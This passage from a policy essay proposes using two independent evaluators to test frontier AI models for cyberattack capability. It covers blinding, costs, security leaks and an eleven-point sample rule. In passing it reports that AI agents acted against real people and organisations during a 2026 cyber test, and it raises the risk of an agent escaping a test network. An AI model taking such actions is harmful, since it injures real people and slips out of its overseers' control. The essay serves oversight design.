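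Unequal access would waste much of the second evaluator's effort. If only one evaluator has the version without safeguards, it is hard to tell whether a difference between their results comes from their methods. Charnock and colleagues suggest that grey-box access might suit models that are much more capable than their predecessors, and that white-box access might suit models whose release depends on the result. They also stress that evaluators need lasting access to the same version, because nobody can repeat a test on a model that the developer has replaced. The developer should confirm that the version works with ordinary tools before testing starts, to avoid repeating the problem in the o1 tests.

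Blinding keeps a reassuring first result from discouraging the second evaluator, but it partly conflicts with the European code, under which evaluation teams should receive information such as past test results where appropriate. The regulator can satisfy both aims by releasing earlier results only after both evaluators have submitted their own.

The regulator should also ask the evaluators to use different methods, so that both miss fewer of the same capabilities. Two evaluators who share everything will have the same blind spots, even though sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure is efficient and the European code encourages developers to do it for that reason. Each evaluator could send the regulator a plan before testing, and the regulator could ask for changes if the plans are too similar. The regulator should not force an evaluator to use a poor method just to be different. Requiring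 each evaluator to write some of its own tasks and build its own scaffold is a reasonable minimum.

Each evaluator should sign a separate report, because a joint report lets one evaluator use the other's work to hide weaknesses in its own. The developer should be able to ask for cuts that protect secrets or public safety, but it should not decide on them or edit the conclusions. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and even a fair company might use such a right to soften criticism.

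Legal liability would give evaluators a strong reason to search hard, especially if each had to pay for the whole loss, as the free-riding model suggests. But one lawsuit could close a small nonprofit, and the threat of one might drive good evaluators out of the field or make them report dangers on weak evidence. A gentler option is to publish track records showing which capabilities each evaluator missed and someone else later found. This works only if misses are discovered, so the regulator would need to monitor what users and researchers find after release.

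When the evaluators disagree about whether a success was valid, a panel appointed by the regulator should decide, and it should include nobody from the developer or either evaluator. A developer that chose the panel would have a second chance to seek a favorable opinion.

### What a second evaluator costs

The scarcest resource is probably people. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that experts with both subject knowledge and elicitation skill are rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reports that the experts who led the drafting assumed the European rules would cover about 5 to 15 developers. Suppose ten developers each release four models a year that need testing for cyberattack skills. One evaluator per model, working for 20 business days, would take about 800 team-days a year, or between three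 and four full-time teams. Two evaluators per model, working for 30 days each to allow time to compare results, would take 2,400 team-days, or more than ten teams, for cyberattack testing alone.

Exempting models that are clearly no more capable than earlier ones would reduce this load, but a broad rule could still leave every model with two rushed evaluations instead of one good one. The regulator also needs skilled staff. The drafters recommended increasing the EU's AI safety unit to 100 people, even though their code did not require the regulator to select evaluators or settle their disputes.

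The delay depends on whether the evaluators test at the same time or one after the other. If they test at the same time, the second adds almost nothing to the 20 business days that one evaluator needs, though comparing results might add another ten. If one starts when the other finishes, the wait is at least 40 business days. Developers' staff would also have to spend time managing accounts, answering questions and handling security. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to manage each evaluation and using standard terms, which would save some negotiation.

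Computing costs less than staff, at least for the tests whose prices are known. At the UK institute's prices, a second evaluator's runs on a hundred cyberattack tasks would add about $10,000, and the evaluator's staff could easily cost more.

Security is a more serious objection. An evaluator may learn how to bypass a model's safeguards, or have a version that never refuses requests. Charnock and colleagues warn that this information could help attackers if it leaked, and that evaluators who work for several developers might carry one company's secrets to another. If each evaluator had a 1 per cent chance of a serious leak, using two would raise the total chance to about 2 per cent. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the model on their own servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts and showing the most sensitive documents only in a supervised room. These measures are common in other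 industries, but they add to the cost.

The tests can also cause harm, as when AI agents acted against real people and organisations during the UK institute's cyber testing in July 2026. A second full assessment gives such agents roughly twice as much time to cause an accident, possibly under less experienced supervision. Although a second evaluator can catch a capability the first one missed, it can also make a mistake that lets an agent escape. The two evaluators should therefore tell each other about safety incidents immediately, even while their results remain secret.

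### Three ways to spend the money

The table compares a full second assessment with two alternatives. It uses the same invented miss rates as before, with each evaluator missing 30 per cent of capabilities and a correlation of 0.3 between their misses. The range in the last row comes from the earlier break-even calculation.

| Option | Extra cost | Share of capabilities still missed |
|---|---|---|
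| No change | None | 30% |
| Full second assessment | One assessment | About 15% |
| Repeat of a random fifth of the tests | A fifth of an assessment | About 27% |
| Twice the budget for the first evaluator | One assessment | 10 to 20%, depending on how much the budget helps |

The table understates the value of a partial repeat because it counts only the misses that the repeat finds directly. A partial repeat is much better at revealing faults that affect many tasks. Suppose a faulty setting hid successes on ten of the first evaluator's 50 tasks. If a second evaluator repeats ten of the 50 at random, it has a 92 per cent chance of including at least one affected task. If it succeeds on half of the affected tasks it tries, it will expose the problem about two times in three. The regulator could then order a full second assessment. But if the fault hid a success on only one task, the same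 check would find it just 10 per cent of the time.

A random check might also make the first evaluator more careful, as re-measurement may have done in Gujarat. This can work only if the evaluator does not know in advance which tasks the regulator will select. The selection should also include results far below the threshold, because a badly run test can produce them.

Giving the first evaluator more money is the simplest option because no new organisation needs access to the model. It is also the best option when that evaluator ran short of time or tokens, but it does not correct a bias towards the developer.

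A sensible order is to fund good elicitation first, then add random repeats for most subjects, and reserve full second assessments for the few capabilities where a miss could be catastrophic. The weakness is that the regulator could misjudge which capabilities those are.

### A sample requirement for cyberattack

The sample rule below covers a model's ability to take over a company network without human help. Cyberattack capability suits testing by two evaluators because a reviewer can check a reported success against the logs and because results depend heavily on the evaluator's tools and budget. The numbers in the rule are starting points that a regulator should adjust with experience.

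1. The rule applies to any new model that scores higher on a short set of cyberattack tests than every model already assessed under the rule. This saves scarce experts for models that may be more dangerous than earlier ones. The developer must use a large token budget in the short tests, because a miss at this stage would exempt the model from everything that follows.

2. The regulator draws two evaluators at random from a list of qualified organisations with no shared owners. The developer can object only on grounds of security or a conflict of interest, and the regulator decides whether the objection is valid. This prevents the developer from shopping for lenient evaluators, but lets it keep out an organisation that works for a competitor.

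3. The developer pays the regulator, which pays each evaluator the same fixed fee and covers computing separately. The fee does not depend on the result, so neither evaluator earns more by pleasing the developer. Covering computing separately means that an evaluator does not save money by stopping long runs early.

4. Both evaluators receive the same near-final version, with cyber safeguards off, for at least 20 business days. The developer keeps that version available until the evaluators have settled any dispute. Refusals could otherwise hide the same skill from both evaluators, and they could not rerun each other's tests if the version disappeared.

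5. Each evaluator builds its own scaffold and at least half of its tasks, and both run the remaining tasks from a common set. They raise the token budget until the success rate levels off or reaches a maximum that the regulator has set. The common tasks make it easier to trace errors in scoring, and the separate ones reduce the risk that both evaluators depend on the same faulty test.

6. Both evaluators run the model on closed, monitored networks and report any safety incident to the regulator and each other within 24 hours. The July incident shows why this is necessary. A closed network may hide attacks that need the open internet, so the regulator can authorise one evaluator with strong security to test those. Here the danger of a second test may outweigh its value.

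7. Neither evaluator sees the other's results, or the developer's, until both have submitted signed reports. They then have ten business days to compare their work and try approaches that neither has used. The first stage keeps their judgements separate, and the second lets them build on each other's ideas.

8. If either evaluator records a valid success, the developer must treat the capability as present. A three-person panel chosen by the regulator rules on disputed successes within five business days, and the developer may not release the model before then. The short deadline limits the cost of a false alarm. The panel cannot dismiss a success just because the other evaluator failed.

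9. The regulator publishes both reports, and decides whether to remove dangerous details or trade secrets. The developer can publish a reply but cannot change the reports. Publishing both also stops the developer from showing the public only the more flattering one.

10. If the regulator cannot find two qualified evaluators, it gives one evaluator twice the budget and says so when it publishes the report. A weak second evaluator would add little apart from a misleading signature.

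11. After two years, the regulator counts the valid successes that only one evaluator found and gives both evaluators several models with known hidden skills. The count of successes cannot reveal what both evaluators missed, but the models with hidden skills can give a rough idea. If second evaluators find almost nothing new in either exercise, the regulator should replace the full second assessment with random repeats and spend the savings on better elicitation.
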